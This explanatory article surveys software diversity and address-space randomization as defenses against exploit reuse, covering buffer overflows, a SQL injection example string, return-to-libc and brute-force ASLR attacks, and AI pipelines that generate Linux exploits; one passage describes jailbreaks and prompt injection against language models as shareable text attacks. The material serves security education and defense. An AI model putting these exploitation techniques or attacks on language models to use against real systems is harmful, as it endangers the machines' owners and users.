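# Artificial software diversity and moving-target defense: can copies of one program, or of one language model, be made to resist the same attack?

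## Identical software and the exploit that works on every copy

Artificial software diversity refers to computer-security techniques that make copies of a program differ internally while still doing the same job. Moving-target defense is the related practice of changing such internal details repeatedly while a system is in use. Both respond to the fact that a vendor builds a program once and ships the same bytes to everyone. If the program has a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that lets an attacker make it do something its owner did not intend, every copy has that flaw in the same place.

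An exploit is an input or program that an attacker writes to take advantage of a vulnerability. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, describes how attackers usually work. The attacker downloads an identical copy of the software that the victims run, probes it for flaws, turns one of them into an exploit, and uses that exploit against every system running the program. Security researchers call a population of such similar systems a monoculture. Mass production makes software cheap, but it also makes attacks on a monoculture easier, because exploit reuse (using one exploit, unchanged or nearly so, against many targets) takes almost no extra effort.

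Diversity tries to make the exploit fail by randomizing details that the attacker could otherwise learn from their own copy of the program. It does not remove the underlying flaw.

### How a buffer overflow takes over a program

While a program runs, its instructions and data sit in the computer's memory, where each byte has a numbered address that the processor uses to find it. Most programs consist of functions, pieces of code that call one another. Before the processor jumps into a function, it records the return address, which is the address of the instruction where it should resume afterwards. It stores this address in a region of memory called the stack, in a block (the stack frame) that also holds the function's own variables. When the function finishes, the processor reads the return address and continues from there.

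One of those variables may be a buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory that receives input. The C language does not check that the input fits. If a programmer copies 200 bytes into a 100-byte buffer, the surplus overwrites whatever lies beyond the buffer, which on common machines includes the return address. An accidental buffer overflow usually crashes the program, but an attacker can choose the surplus bytes so that they replace the return address with the address of machine instructions the attacker has also supplied. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to those instructions and runs them with all the privileges of the program.

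In October 1996 somebody posted a buffer-overflow exploit for lpr, the Linux command that sends a file to the printer. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) used it as a test case. The lpr program accepts text through its `-C` option, and a function named `card` copies that text into a fixed-size buffer on the stack. The attacker supplies text that is too long for the buffer, so the copy runs past the end and replaces `card`'s return address with the address of the original text, which Linux keeps in a separate area for command-line arguments. That text contains instructions that start a command shell, and they run when `card` returns. Because lpr runs as root, the account with unlimited rights, the shell does too, which gives an ordinary user control of the machine.

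To do this, the attacker needs to know the distance from the start of the buffer to the return address, and the address where the attack code sits. A mistake in either one makes the attack fail, which is why Forrest and colleagues call such scripts brittle. But anyone with a copy of lpr can measure both, and the measurements hold for every identical copy.

### The Morris worm and the argument from biology

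The Internet had already seen what a difference between machines could do to an overflow. On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, began to spread through a network of about 60,000 computers. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, give an account of the program from the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that took it apart. It infected only two makes of machine, Suns and VAXes. (The figure of 6,000 infected computers that went round the press grew out of a guess that a tenth of MIT's own machines had it.)

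The worm could enter a machine through a buffer overflow in `finger`, a service that gives out information about users. The worm's author had written that attack for VAX machines, and it failed on Suns. The worm could also enter through the mail program `sendmail`, whose debugging mode let an incoming message name a program as its recipient and so run commands. This attack needed no memory addresses, and it worked on both makes. The worm still had to run its own code once inside, so it carried one version for each make and tried both in turn.

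Eichin and Rochlis list "Diversity is good" among their lessons because most machines on the network were never in danger, and they compare this to genetic diversity. The two routes suggest that the protection was limited. Being a different make of machine stopped the attack that depended on machine-level details, but not the entry through `sendmail`. Even where the difference mattered, two makes were few enough for one author to prepare for both.

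Forrest and colleagues cite the worm as an early sign that diversity matters to security, and develop the biological comparison. An ecosystem dominated by a few species becomes susceptible to fire, infestation and disease. Low genetic diversity causes health problems in endangered species and closely bred animals. Vertebrate immune systems differ between individuals, which helps slow the spread of an infection through a population. Computer manufacturers, by contrast, aim to make every component identical. Forrest and colleagues grant that the manufacturers have good reasons, because identical systems behave consistently, applications move easily between them, and debugging, distribution and maintenance are simpler. But an attack script developed on one machine will probably work on thousands of others.

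The biological analogy is suggestive, but the case for diversity rests on cost and doesn't need it. If an attacker had to craft every intrusion for one particular machine, attacks would become far more expensive, only sites with valuable information would be worth attacking, and those sites could afford stronger protection. This assumes that tailoring an exploit takes scarce skilled labor, which artificial intelligence makes less certain. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) observes that today's mass attacks on a given target, such as those of worms and botnets, typically all fail or all succeed. He then models attack agents creative enough to make each attempt different. Diversity therefore has to be judged against attackers for whom the second exploit may be much cheaper than it was in 1997.

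### Program evolution and the padded stack

The idea of diversifying programs automatically is older than the lpr experiment. Cohen (1993), in *Operating system protection through program evolution*, proposed automatically creating equivalent programs, meaning programs that always produce identical outputs from identical inputs. University of Auckland lecture slides with the same title list Cohen's techniques, which include swapping instructions for others with the same effect, reordering them, renaming variables, adding and removing jumps, and inserting garbage code. An attack that defeats one version may then fail on the next.

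Cohen did not expect any of this to make a program unbreakable. Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, quote the aim as a cost of attack "too high to be worth performing", even against someone who has the machine in hand and could succeed eventually. Cohen also judged that the safest place to vary a program was the factory, before it ships, though this took more effort than sending everyone the same copy. (Compilers that do it on a large scale came later.)

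Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, point out that two kinds of transformation in the 1997 paper, adding or deleting code that has no function and reordering code, also appear in Cohen's. Forrest and colleagues added a general rule and a working demonstration, the first practical one that Homescu and colleagues know of. The rule is to find properties that a programming language's definition leaves open but compilers always settle the same way, and to randomize them. Exploits often depend on these properties, though a correct program cannot.

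For the demonstration, they modified gcc, a widely used compiler that translates source code into machine instructions. Whenever a function allocated more than 16 bytes on the stack, the modified gcc added a random multiple of 8 bytes of padding, from 8 to 64. They left smaller allocations unchanged because they reasoned that an overflow attack needs a fairly large buffer to hold its code. They then compiled lpr with the modified gcc and ran the published exploit against it on Debian Linux 1.1. The attack failed because the buffer had grown and the long text no longer reached `card`'s return address.

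The padding had a negligible effect on processor time in the two test programs, gzip (a file compressor) and gcc itself, though Forrest and colleagues expected that it might slow other programs somewhat. It increased stack space by roughly 10 to 15 percent. In gzip, only 17 of 125 stack slots were above the threshold, but they accounted for 93 percent of the program's stack use. In gcc, 313 of 6,183 slots were above it, and they accounted for 64.7 percent.

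This evidence is thin. Forrest and colleagues tried one exploit on one program and did not report how often it succeeded across many differently padded copies. The exploit also predated the padding. Since the modified compiler always adds at least 8 bytes, an exploit built for the exact layout of an ordinary lpr should fail on every padded copy, whatever the random choice. The result confirms that the attack depended on the layout, but it doesn't show how an attacker who knew about the padding would have fared.

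### Counting what the attacker must guess

Entropy measures how much an attacker must guess, in bits, where *n* bits means 2^*n* equally likely possibilities. If the compiler picks each of its eight paddings equally often, the distance to the return address has three bits of entropy, because 2^3 = 8. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so ten bits give 1,024 and twenty bits give about a million.

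Three bits allow only eight possible paddings, which is little protection. Suppose an attacker compiles lpr with the modified gcc, gets 24 bytes of padding, and builds an exploit for that copy. The exploit will work on about one in eight of the other copies, so if 80,000 machines each had their own lpr, it would work on about 10,000 of them. The other machines would also be vulnerable, because the compiler chooses the padding only once, when it builds the program. A user who wants to attack one machine can restart lpr after each failure and try the eight possibilities in turn, succeeding after four or five tries on average.

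The number of guesses an attacker needs is a better measure of protection than the number of variants (the differing copies that a diversity method produces). With 17 padded slots and eight choices for each, gzip has 8^17 possible layouts, or 2^51, which is more than two quadrillion. Hardly any two copies would match. Yet an attack that depends on a single distance inside gzip would have only eight possibilities to guess among, or three bits, as in lpr, because the other sixteen choices would not affect it.

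Even three bits may overstate the protection that padding gives. Suppose the return address would sit 108 bytes from the start of a 100-byte buffer without padding. The padding moves it to one of eight places, from 116 to 172 bytes from the start. An attacker who knows this could fill that whole range with back-to-back copies of the same four-byte address, and fifteen copies would cover all eight places. The attacker then has nothing left to guess, as long as overwriting the other data in that part of the stack doesn't make the function fail before it returns.

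The second number in the lpr attack was not random. Forrest and colleagues note that the padding does not move the original copy of the text, which stays in a highly predictable location, and they name that location as a candidate for further randomization. Larsen and colleagues compare diversity to cryptography because both give probabilistic protection. An attack can always succeed by luck, so a serious implementation has to offer high entropy.

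### The monoculture debate of 2003

Six years after the lpr experiment, the argument about uniformity reached a wider public. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) attacked the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which by one count made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The report was published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned of software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft. Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after co-authoring the report, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

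Geer and colleagues are mainly concerned with cascade failure, in which each computer that an attack takes over goes on to attack others. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly this way because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Spare machines protect well against random breakdowns but are useless against a cascade, because an attack that can reach every machine will take over the spares too. Geer and colleagues conclude that a society should spread its risk, as farmers do by growing more than one crop. They propose that no operating system should exceed half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

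Two equally common systems have one bit of entropy between them, and an attacker doesn't even need to guess which one a target runs if a worm can carry an exploit for each, much as the Morris worm carried code for two makes of machine. A month earlier, in a post to a security mailing list, Crispin Cowan had also warned against borrowing the case for diversity from engineers who deal with random, independent faults (Cowan, 2003, *Re: Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*). An intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, but running both also takes the defender about twice the effort, so on those terms the defender gains nothing relative to the attacker.

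The best-known reply is Dave Aucsmith's in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a printed exchange between the two. He argues that enterprises standardize to cut the costs of procurement, operation and maintenance, and that security is only one of the factors they weigh. A company that writes its own applications would have to rewrite them for every platform it keeps. He notes that no airline buys as many types of aircraft as possible to prevent one design defect from grounding its whole fleet. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (2003), Aucsmith also questions the premise, asking what it means for networks to run "essentially the same software" when versions and configurations vary.

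Aucsmith is right about the costs, which are a strong argument against buying two or three rival operating systems but a much weaker one against a padded stack. They come from differences that administrators and application programmers have to deal with, whereas the variants of one program behave alike in normal use. Cowan's arithmetic also changes because a machine makes the variants. The defender can produce the thousandth about as easily as the second, while the attacker may have to do fresh work for each.

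Forrest and colleagues concede that randomization complicates testing and can expose hidden bugs in harmless programs that happened to rely on the old layout. They also concede that many flaws lie in what a program does when it works exactly as written, so every variant inherits them. The debugging mode in `sendmail` was a flaw of this kind. The industry still moved toward randomization. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would randomize the placement of its code, and Geer felt "total vindication", CIO Insight reports.

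### Many sessions, one set of weights

A publicly deployed language model is also a monoculture, because millions of sessions run on the same weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Almost everything the model can do depends on them. Sessions can still differ through sampling: the model computes a probability for every candidate for the next word, and the software around it usually draws one at random, so the same question can get two different answers. Sessions may also differ in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's text. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in data, such as a web page, that the model then follows. Either attack can be a few lines of ordinary text, as easy to share as the lpr script was, and need not contain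 any memory addresses.

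## When a difference between copies stops an attack

Two copies of a program can differ in thousands of details and still be vulnerable to the same exploit. Whether a difference protects them depends on five conditions. This list synthesizes research on artificial diversity and is not a standard test in the field.

- The attack depends on the property that differs between copies.
- The attacker does not know the value of that property in the target copy.
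- The property has too many possible values for the attacker to guess.
- Each copy draws its value independently of the others.
- The program still behaves the same in normal use.

Making more variants of a program does not help against an attack that does not depend on the property being varied. Forrest and colleagues, reviewing common kinds of attack, expect random memory layouts to help mainly against buffer overflows. They doubt that changes to the compiler would prevent race conditions, in which two programs interfere with each other through a shared resource, often a file. They would rather use cryptography against forged network addresses.

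In *Independence From Obfuscation*, Pucella and Schneider assume that the attacker already has the original program and the tool that randomizes it. The only secret is the key, a random value that determines which variant the tool produces. An attacker who learns a copy's key can work out its layout and build an exploit for it as easily as for an ordinary copy, and can perhaps automate the writing of attacks for other variants too.

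If the difference between copies has too few possible values, an attacker can try them all, as with the eight paddings in lpr. No fixed number of bits is enough for every system, because the number needed depends on how fast the attacker can try values and whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

Copies that don't draw their random values independently can look well protected when examined one at a time. If a vendor randomizes a program with forty bits of entropy but ships that single build to everybody, every copy has the same layout, and an attacker can learn it by downloading one. The same problem is harder to notice when every copy computes its "random" values from something the copies share, such as the release date.

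Requiring unchanged behavior rules out trivial defenses, such as making a program crash on every input, which would meet the other requirements on the list. It also rules out some defenses that would stop attacks. Forrest and colleagues consider giving common system files a different name on each machine so that intruding code could not find them. They expect this to be highly effective, but administrators could not find the files either without a secure tool for translating the names back.

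### Randomizing what the language leaves arbitrary

In 1997, Forrest and colleagues proposed randomizing whatever a programming language's definition leaves open. The definition of C, for example, requires the elements of an array to lie next to one another in order, but it leaves open where in memory the array begins and which of two separate variables comes first. Forrest and colleagues argue that "arbitrary" in a language definition should mean random, not "unspecified but usually constant".

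C doesn't define what happens when a program writes past the end of an array, so the effect of a buffer overflow depends on what is stored there. Randomizing the memory layout changes the result of an attack without affecting how correct programs behave. Forrest and colleagues also see a benefit for testing, since a program that keeps working under random variation is more trustworthy than one that doesn't.

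A random layout is closer to a password or private key than to a secret design. It is an automatically generated secret that an exploit has to match but correct code never has to use. Some may object that this is security through obscurity, the practice of hiding how a system works and hoping that nobody finds out. Forrest and colleagues share the usual distrust of secret designs, which often turn out to have serious flaws once they become public. But with a random layout, the defender can publish the method and keep only the random values private.

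### A database attack that breaks no rules

Database injection is a hard case for this principle. Many websites keep their records in a database and retrieve them with queries written in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up a visitor by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '...'`

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` turns this into a different query:

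`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

Since `'a'='a'` is always true, the condition now holds for every row, and the database returns the records of all users. The attack involves no memory overflow. The website's program pasted in the text as it was written to do, and the database ran the resulting query correctly. Copies of the website with different random memory layouts would therefore all return the same records when given the same text.

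Pucella and Schneider use the term *interface attack* for an attack that produces equivalent behavior in every variant, and they call mechanically generated diversity "useless" against it. They also explain that no tool could catch such an attack by only comparing variants, because without a separate specification of what the program should do, an interface attack looks like any other input.

A defender could still vary something that the injection does depend on. Forrest and colleagues suggest giving library routines and system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) different names on each machine, so that foreign code would call names that do not exist there. The same idea would work for SQL. If each installation attached its own secret number to every SQL keyword, the site's programmers could write their queries with the number, and a filter in front of the database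 could reject any keyword without it. The visitor's plain `OR` would then cause an error. Diversity can therefore stop this attack, but the defender has to randomize the language of the queries. That takes more work than rearranging memory, because every program that writes queries must have the secret and none may reveal it, for instance in an error message.

### Diversity as an unreliable type check

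Languages such as Java prevent buffer overflows by checking every array access and stopping the program when one falls outside the array. This is part of strong typing, a set of rules about which operations a program may perform on which data. Pucella and Schneider compare diversity with strong typing. In a program with a random layout, an attacker who writes outside an array will probably miss the intended target and crash the program. Diversity therefore acts like a type checker that catches a violation with some probability *p*. Against a single attempt with an exploit built for another copy, the three bits of padding in lpr would give a *p* of about 7/8.

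"Independence from Obfuscation: A Semantic Framework for Diversity" defines a *resistable attack* as an input that produces behavior in one variant that some other variant cannot produce. A machine that runs a fixed set of variants side by side, and allows an output only if all of them are about to produce it, stops exactly the inputs that are resistable attacks for that set. If the machine picks the variants at random, it has some chance of catching any input on which variants can differ, which makes it a probabilistic type checker.

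Strong typing is stricter than diversity. In a small C-like language, Pucella and Schneider prove that it stops every resistable attack on the memory layout, but it also stops programs that are not under attack. One example program reads a value from outside an array, never uses the value, and prints a fixed message. A type checker halts this program, but all its variants print the same message, so by their definition no attack has taken place. They then design a looser checker, closer to what diversity does, that allows such a read as long as no output depends on the value. But they also prove that when their randomizing tool has an unlimited supply of keys, any checker that catches every resistable attack will also stop some inputs that are not resistable attacks.

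Strong typing seems preferable to diversity if it catches everything that diversity catches, and does so every time. Pucella and Schneider agree that eliminating vulnerabilities is better than making them hard to exploit, but they defend diversity on practical grounds because it works on old programs in any language, even without the source code, and avoids the overhead of checking every array access. They admit that their framework leaves out the value of *p*, which is what a defender most needs to know.

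### Bounds on the attacker's chances

In *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks*, Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues (2017) use a method from cryptography to calculate an attacker's chance of success. They set up a game between an attacker and a program with a buffer overflow. The attacker can send inputs and watch the responses, and wins by finding an input that overflows the buffer without crashing the program. A defense is good if the attacker's chance of winning is tiny.

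A stack canary is a random value that sits between the buffer and the return address. The program checks the value before a function returns and stops if it has changed. An attacker who overwrites everything up to the return address must write the correct canary, so if the canary has *n* random bits, the chance of success is at most 1/2^*n* per attempt.

For address-space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads a program's code and data at random memory addresses, the chance per attempt is *V*/2^*n*. Here 2^*n* is the number of possible addresses and *V* is the number that would serve the attacker's purpose. After *q* attempts the bound is

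*qV* / 2^*n*

if the system draws a new layout after every attempt, and

*qV* / (2^*n* − *q*)

if it keeps the old one, because each failure then rules out one possibility. If the attacker has already learned some bits of the secret, those bits come off *n*.

Ochoa and colleagues assume that *V*, the number of useful places to jump to in a program, is 2^16 (about 65,000), which cancels sixteen bits of the randomness. They also assume that an administrator blocks the attacker after 2^25 attempts at one per millisecond, which takes about nine hours, not the nine days given in the paper. With 64-bit addresses, the attacker's chance of success is then 2^(25+16−64) = 2^−23, or one in eight million. With 32-bit addresses, the same formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees no protection. Both results treat every bit of the address as random, a simplification that favors the defender.

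Ochoa and colleagues also calculate the effect of combining defenses. Adding a 64-bit canary to 64-bit ASLR lowers the bound from 2^−23 to 2^−87, because the attacker must guess both the canary and the address. PointGuard, which encrypts the addresses a program stores in memory, adds nothing to ASLR by this measure. The attacker still has to hit one valid address, and scrambling the addresses twice does not make that harder. The entropies of two defenses therefore add up only when the attacker has to guess two separate things.

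### One machine and ten thousand

These bounds describe an attack on one machine, and a population of machines needs a separate calculation. Suppose 10,000 machines run the same flawed program, the exploit must match a twenty-bit value (about a million possibilities), and each machine keeps its value after a failed attempt.

If all 10,000 machines share one value, the attacker can spread guesses across them in any way and will find the value after about half a million guesses on average. The exploit then works on every machine. If each machine's value is chosen independently, the attacker needs about half a million guesses per machine, or some five billion to take over all of them. That is 10,000 times as many guesses, even though each machine's value has no more entropy than before.

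But an attacker may need only one machine, as a way into a company's network. If the attacker makes one guess at each of the 10,000 machines, the chance of breaking into at least one is about 1 percent, whether or not the machines share a value. Independent values protect the remaining machines after a break-in but do almost nothing to prevent the first one. Larsen and colleagues similarly write that diversity confines an attack to a small number of targets, on which the attacker still gets full control.

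A defense can also help a population while doing almost nothing for each member. The padding in lpr, for instance, would slow a worm but not someone who kept attacking the same machine. A bank protecting its own server depends on the random bits on that server, and variation elsewhere helps only because an attacker can't learn the server's secret from other copies.

### What it costs to tailor an exploit

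The economic argument for diversity is that it makes attackers do more work. Let *F* be the effort needed to find a vulnerability and write the first exploit, *a* the effort needed to adapt that exploit to one more variant, and *N* the number of targets. Attacking all the targets takes about *F* in total if they are identical copies, and about *F* + *Na* if they are independent variants.

If an exploit costs *F* = $100,000 to develop and works on *N* = 10,000 identical copies, the attack costs $10 per target. If the copies differ and adapting the exploit costs *a* = $100 per target, the total rises from $100,000 to $1,100,000, eleven times as much. If adapting it costs $1 per target, the total is $110,000, only a tenth more. Diversity makes a real difference once *a* is at least comparable to *F*/*N*, which is $10 here.

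The adaptation cost also determines who is worth attacking. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarizes a simple 2025 model by Carlini and colleagues in which an exploit's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost *F* of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Diversity adds an adaptation cost *a* for each victim. Once the attacker has spent *F*, a victim with $20 to steal is worth attacking if *a* is $1 but not if it is $100.

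An attacker who must guess the layout has to repeat the guessing on every machine, so the effort per machine, *a*, grows with the entropy. But if the exploit can read each target's layout, the attacker only has to build that step once, as part of the one-time effort *F*, and *a* drops to nearly zero.

### The 948 Linux exploits

Larsen and colleagues judged in 2014 that adapting an attack to each variant was impractical in most cases, because the attacker would have to repeat the effort for each one. AI now does much of that kind of work. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a pipeline of AI agents that search the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for flaws, write exploits for them and generate patches. The exploits give an ordinary user root access, as the lpr script did.

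The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that, in a mid-October run, agents examined 2,308 candidate flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them within 30 hours, and produced 948 working exploits for a widely used version of Linux. They also demonstrated 291 flaws that leak information. Model usage cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 per exploit.

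*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports 948 exploits, each for a different flaw. The agents did not adapt one exploit to 948 variants of the kernel, so these numbers don't show that tailoring an attack now takes little effort. The run is evidence about *F* and not about *a*. To measure *a*, researchers would have to give an agent one working exploit and many variants of the same flawed program, and record how much effort each further success took.

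Even as an estimate of *F*, $1,279 is rough. It is an average over a bulk run, and it includes the patches and the candidates that led nowhere. It leaves out the work of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its output. Still, it is so far below $100,000 that it changes the example, again with 10,000 targets:

| Cost of adapting the exploit to each machine | Total if *F* = $100,000 | Total if *F* = $1,279 |
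|---|---|---|
| Nothing (identical copies) | $100,000 | $1,279 |
| $1 | $110,000 | $11,279 |
| $100 | $1,100,000 | $1,001,279 |

Cheap discovery is very bad for a monoculture, where an attack now costs about 13 cents per machine, but it does not by itself weaken diversity. With *a* at $100, attacking variants costs almost 800 times as much as attacking identical copies, up from eleven times. If anything, the case for making copies differ is now stronger, provided that *a* has not fallen along with *F*.

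When flaws are cheap to find, the attacker can also avoid paying *a* by searching until they find one that the randomization doesn't affect. If one flaw in fifty were of this kind (an invented figure), finding and exploiting one would cost about $64,000 at OpenAI's average price. That is less than the original $100,000, and the exploit would work on every variant.

Some signs suggest that revising an exploit has become cheaper too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how the security firm XBOW combined three flaws in the Chrome browser into an attack that runs code on a Windows computer when its user opens a web page. One researcher built it with AI agents in six days, for about $40,000 in AI charges. He estimated that such an attack used to take a team of four between six and nine months. The six days followed months of preparation, and people still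 chose the targets and decided which pieces to join. When one version relied on a flaw that Google already knew about, XBOW replaced that part with a backup and the attack worked again. This is closer to adaptation than anything in the Linux run, though XBOW swapped one flaw for another rather than fitting one exploit to many variants.

Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview wrote Linux exploits that included ways to bypass the random placement of the kernel in memory. If such a bypass works out the kernel's location afresh on each machine, the attacker needs to develop it only once, and attacking the ten-thousandth machine takes no more work than if every machine had the kernel in the same place.

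## Address-space randomization and the cost of guessing

The modified compiler in the lpr experiment had to build a separate copy of the program for each user. With address-space layout randomization (ASLR), everybody installs the same file, and the operating system picks random addresses when it loads the program. It first appeared in 2001 in PaX, a set of security patches for Linux. According to the textbook chapter *ASLR*, OpenBSD adopted it in 2003 and Windows in 2007, while macOS applied it to system libraries in 2007 and extended it to full coverage in 2011.

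### What the operating system moves

Every running program has its own range of addresses, called its address space. Four kinds of block in it matter to an attacker. The executable contains the program's own code and data. Libraries contain functions that many programs share, such as the standard C library, libc, which every Unix program loads. The heap provides memory that the program requests as it runs. The fourth is the stack, where the lpr overflow took place.

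Linux moves all four and draws new positions each time a program starts, according to Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*. The executable moves only if its developers compiled it to run at any address. Windows and macOS draw new positions for libraries only when the computer starts, which Binosi and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *The Illusion of Randomness* by restarting machines thousands of times. Windows does the same for executables. Until the next restart, a given library has the same address in every program on the machine, so anyone who can run a program there can look it up. Other machines draw their own positions, so that address doesn't help an attacker target them.

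The system picks one random offset for a whole library, not one for each function. Build tools fix the distances between the library's functions, and the code uses those distances to jump from one function to another. Moving the whole library preserves the distances, but shuffling its functions at load time would break the jumps. Shuffling would also prevent programs from sharing one copy of the library in physical memory, because each program would need a different copy.

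An attacker who has the same library file can therefore look up how far each function lies from the start. The address of any function is

usual base + distance within the library + random offset

and only the offset is unknown. Whoever finds one function has found them all.

The offset also has fewer bits than the address. Operating systems allocate memory in pages, which are 4,096 bytes long on most PCs, and a library has to start at the beginning of a page. This fixes the last 12 bits of its starting address. On 32-bit PCs, PaX also didn't randomize the top 4 bits, so that programs could still reserve large continuous blocks of memory. That left 32 − 12 − 4 = 16 random bits for libraries. The executable also had 16 random bits, and the stack had 24.

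### Attacks that use code already in memory

PaX and OpenBSD blocked attacks that inject their own instructions, as the lpr exploit did, by making each memory page writable or executable, but never both. Whatever an attacker sends to a program is stored in a writable page, so the processor won't run it.

Attackers responded with code-reuse attacks, which run fragments of the target's own code. In the simplest kind, return-to-libc, the overflow replaces a return address with the address of a libc function. If that function is `system`, which runs any command passed to it, the attacker can run commands without supplying any machine instructions. This requires knowing the address of `system`, which depends on the random offset. Non-executable memory and ASLR therefore work best together, since non-executable memory stops attackers from running code they inject and ASLR makes the target's own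 code harder to find.

### Breaking into Apache in 216 seconds

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked a machine with both protections. Their target was the Apache 1.3.29 web server on Linux with PaX. This version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle extension for Apache.

An ordinary return-to-libc attack would have had to guess an address on the stack as well as one in libc, or 24 + 16 = 40 bits in all. Shacham and colleagues instead used a pointer that Apache had left on the stack, so they had to guess only the 16 bits of the library offset.

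Each probe jumped to a guessed address for a libc function that makes a program pause. If the guess was wrong, the process crashed and the connection closed at once. If it was right, the connection hung for 16 seconds, and the attacker could work out the offset and, from that, the address of `system`.

Apache made these crashes harmless to the attacker. Its parent process starts child processes to handle connections and replaces any that crash. Each child begins as a copy of the parent, with the same memory layout, so every replacement had the same offset as the child that crashed. The attacker could therefore try the 65,536 possible offsets in order, needing about 32,768 probes on average.

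In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810 seconds. Each probe used about 200 bytes of network traffic, so a complete search would send at most about 13 megabytes.

Ten trials give only a rough average. If 32,768 probes take 216 seconds, the attacker makes about 150 per second and should exhaust all the possibilities in a little over seven minutes, yet one trial lasted more than thirteen minutes. Either the speed varied between trials or several of the others succeeded early by chance. Even if the true average is slower, the attack would still take only minutes.

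### Why the average is half the possibilities

Suppose there are *N* = 2^*n* possible offsets, all equally likely, and the target keeps the same one throughout. The attacker tries each value once.

The first guess is right with probability 1/*N*. For the second guess to be the right one, the first must fail, which has probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, and the second must then pick the correct value from the *N* − 1 that remain. The probability of both is

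(*N* − 1)/*N* × 1/(*N* − 1) = 1/*N*

The same cancellation happens for every later guess, so the attack is equally likely to succeed on the first try, the last, or any in between. The expected number of guesses is the average of the numbers from 1 to *N*:

(1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2 ≈ 2^(*n*−1)

For 16 bits this gives 32,768. (Drawing a new offset after every crash would only double it.)

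Shacham and colleagues estimated that a 32-bit system could randomize at most 20 bits while loading a program, which would lengthen the attack from 216 seconds to just under an hour. With 28 bits, the same attack takes 2^12 = 4,096 times as long as with 16, or about 10 days. With 40 bits, it takes 2^24 times as long as with 16, or about 115 years.

They therefore recommended 64-bit processors, which they expected, too optimistically, to have at least 40 bits available for randomization. Binosi and colleagues explain that a program's addresses on a typical 64-bit PC use only 47 bits, and the position within a page takes up 12 of those. At most 35 bits remain, which would take about three and a half years to guess at the speed of the Apache attack.

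Shacham and colleagues also considered their attack infeasible at 28 bits, though ten days is not long for a patient attacker, and several machines could share the work if the server can handle more probes. Such an attack is hard to carry out because it would crash the server's processes about 134 million times on average, so the 28 bits protect the server partly by giving its owner plenty of time to notice.

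### One guess at each of a million machines

An attacker who doesn't care which machines they break into can make a single guess at each. If a million machines each use 16 independently drawn random bits to set their address layout, the attacker can expect to break into about 1,000,000/65,536, or 15, of them. With 28 bits the expected number is 0.004, so the attacker has about one chance in 268 of breaking into any.

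| Random bits | Average time to break into one machine, at the speed of the Apache attack | Machines that fall to one guess each, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Under 1 second | About 3,900 |
| 16 | 216 seconds | About 15 |
| 19 | 29 minutes | About 2 |
| 28 | 10 days | Almost certainly none |
| 40 | 115 years | Almost certainly none |

Cutting a million victims to fifteen greatly limits an attacker who wants to compromise as many machines as possible in one pass. A worm, though, can keep spreading from those fifteen. Suppose one infected machine needs 216 seconds to break into another, and each new victim joins the attack. The number of infected machines would then double about every 216 seconds, growing from one to a million in twenty doublings, or 72 minutes. With 28 bits of randomization, the same growth would take about 200 days, which leaves time to find the flaw and install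 a patch.

This simplified calculation ignores the time needed to find targets, but it is consistent with the paper's conclusion that 32-bit ASLR offered only "a small slowdown in worm propagation speed". With sixteen bits of randomization, a script with one fixed address fails almost everywhere, but a script that searches for the address in a loop can still be reused.

### Watching for crashes

A wrong guess at an address usually crashes the program. The PaX design document counts this as a benefit of ASLR because the crashes let the defender detect attacks. The project's general description also assumes that a separate mechanism stops the attacked program after a small, fixed number of crashes. If the limit is ten, an attacker's chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 6,500 with 16 bits of randomness and 1 in 27 million with 28 bits.

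A commenter on the Linux news site LWN pointed out in 2015 that most other systems adopted the random layout without protection against repeated guessing, although that protection is what bounds the attacker's chance of success. Copperhead, the maker of a hardened version of Android, likewise noted that standard Linux lacked the protection found in grsecurity, the product that now includes PaX.

Shacham and colleagues doubted that watching for crashes could work. An administrator would not have time to diagnose an attack that takes 216 seconds. An automatic shutdown would be fast enough, but would give attackers an easy way to take a server offline. They cited reports from 2000 that an hour of downtime cost Amazon about $180,000.

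The defender also cannot easily tell which crashes are dangerous. In 2002 Apache's developers announced that a newly found flaw could do no more than crash the server on 32-bit Unix systems. They corrected the announcement after somebody released a working exploit.

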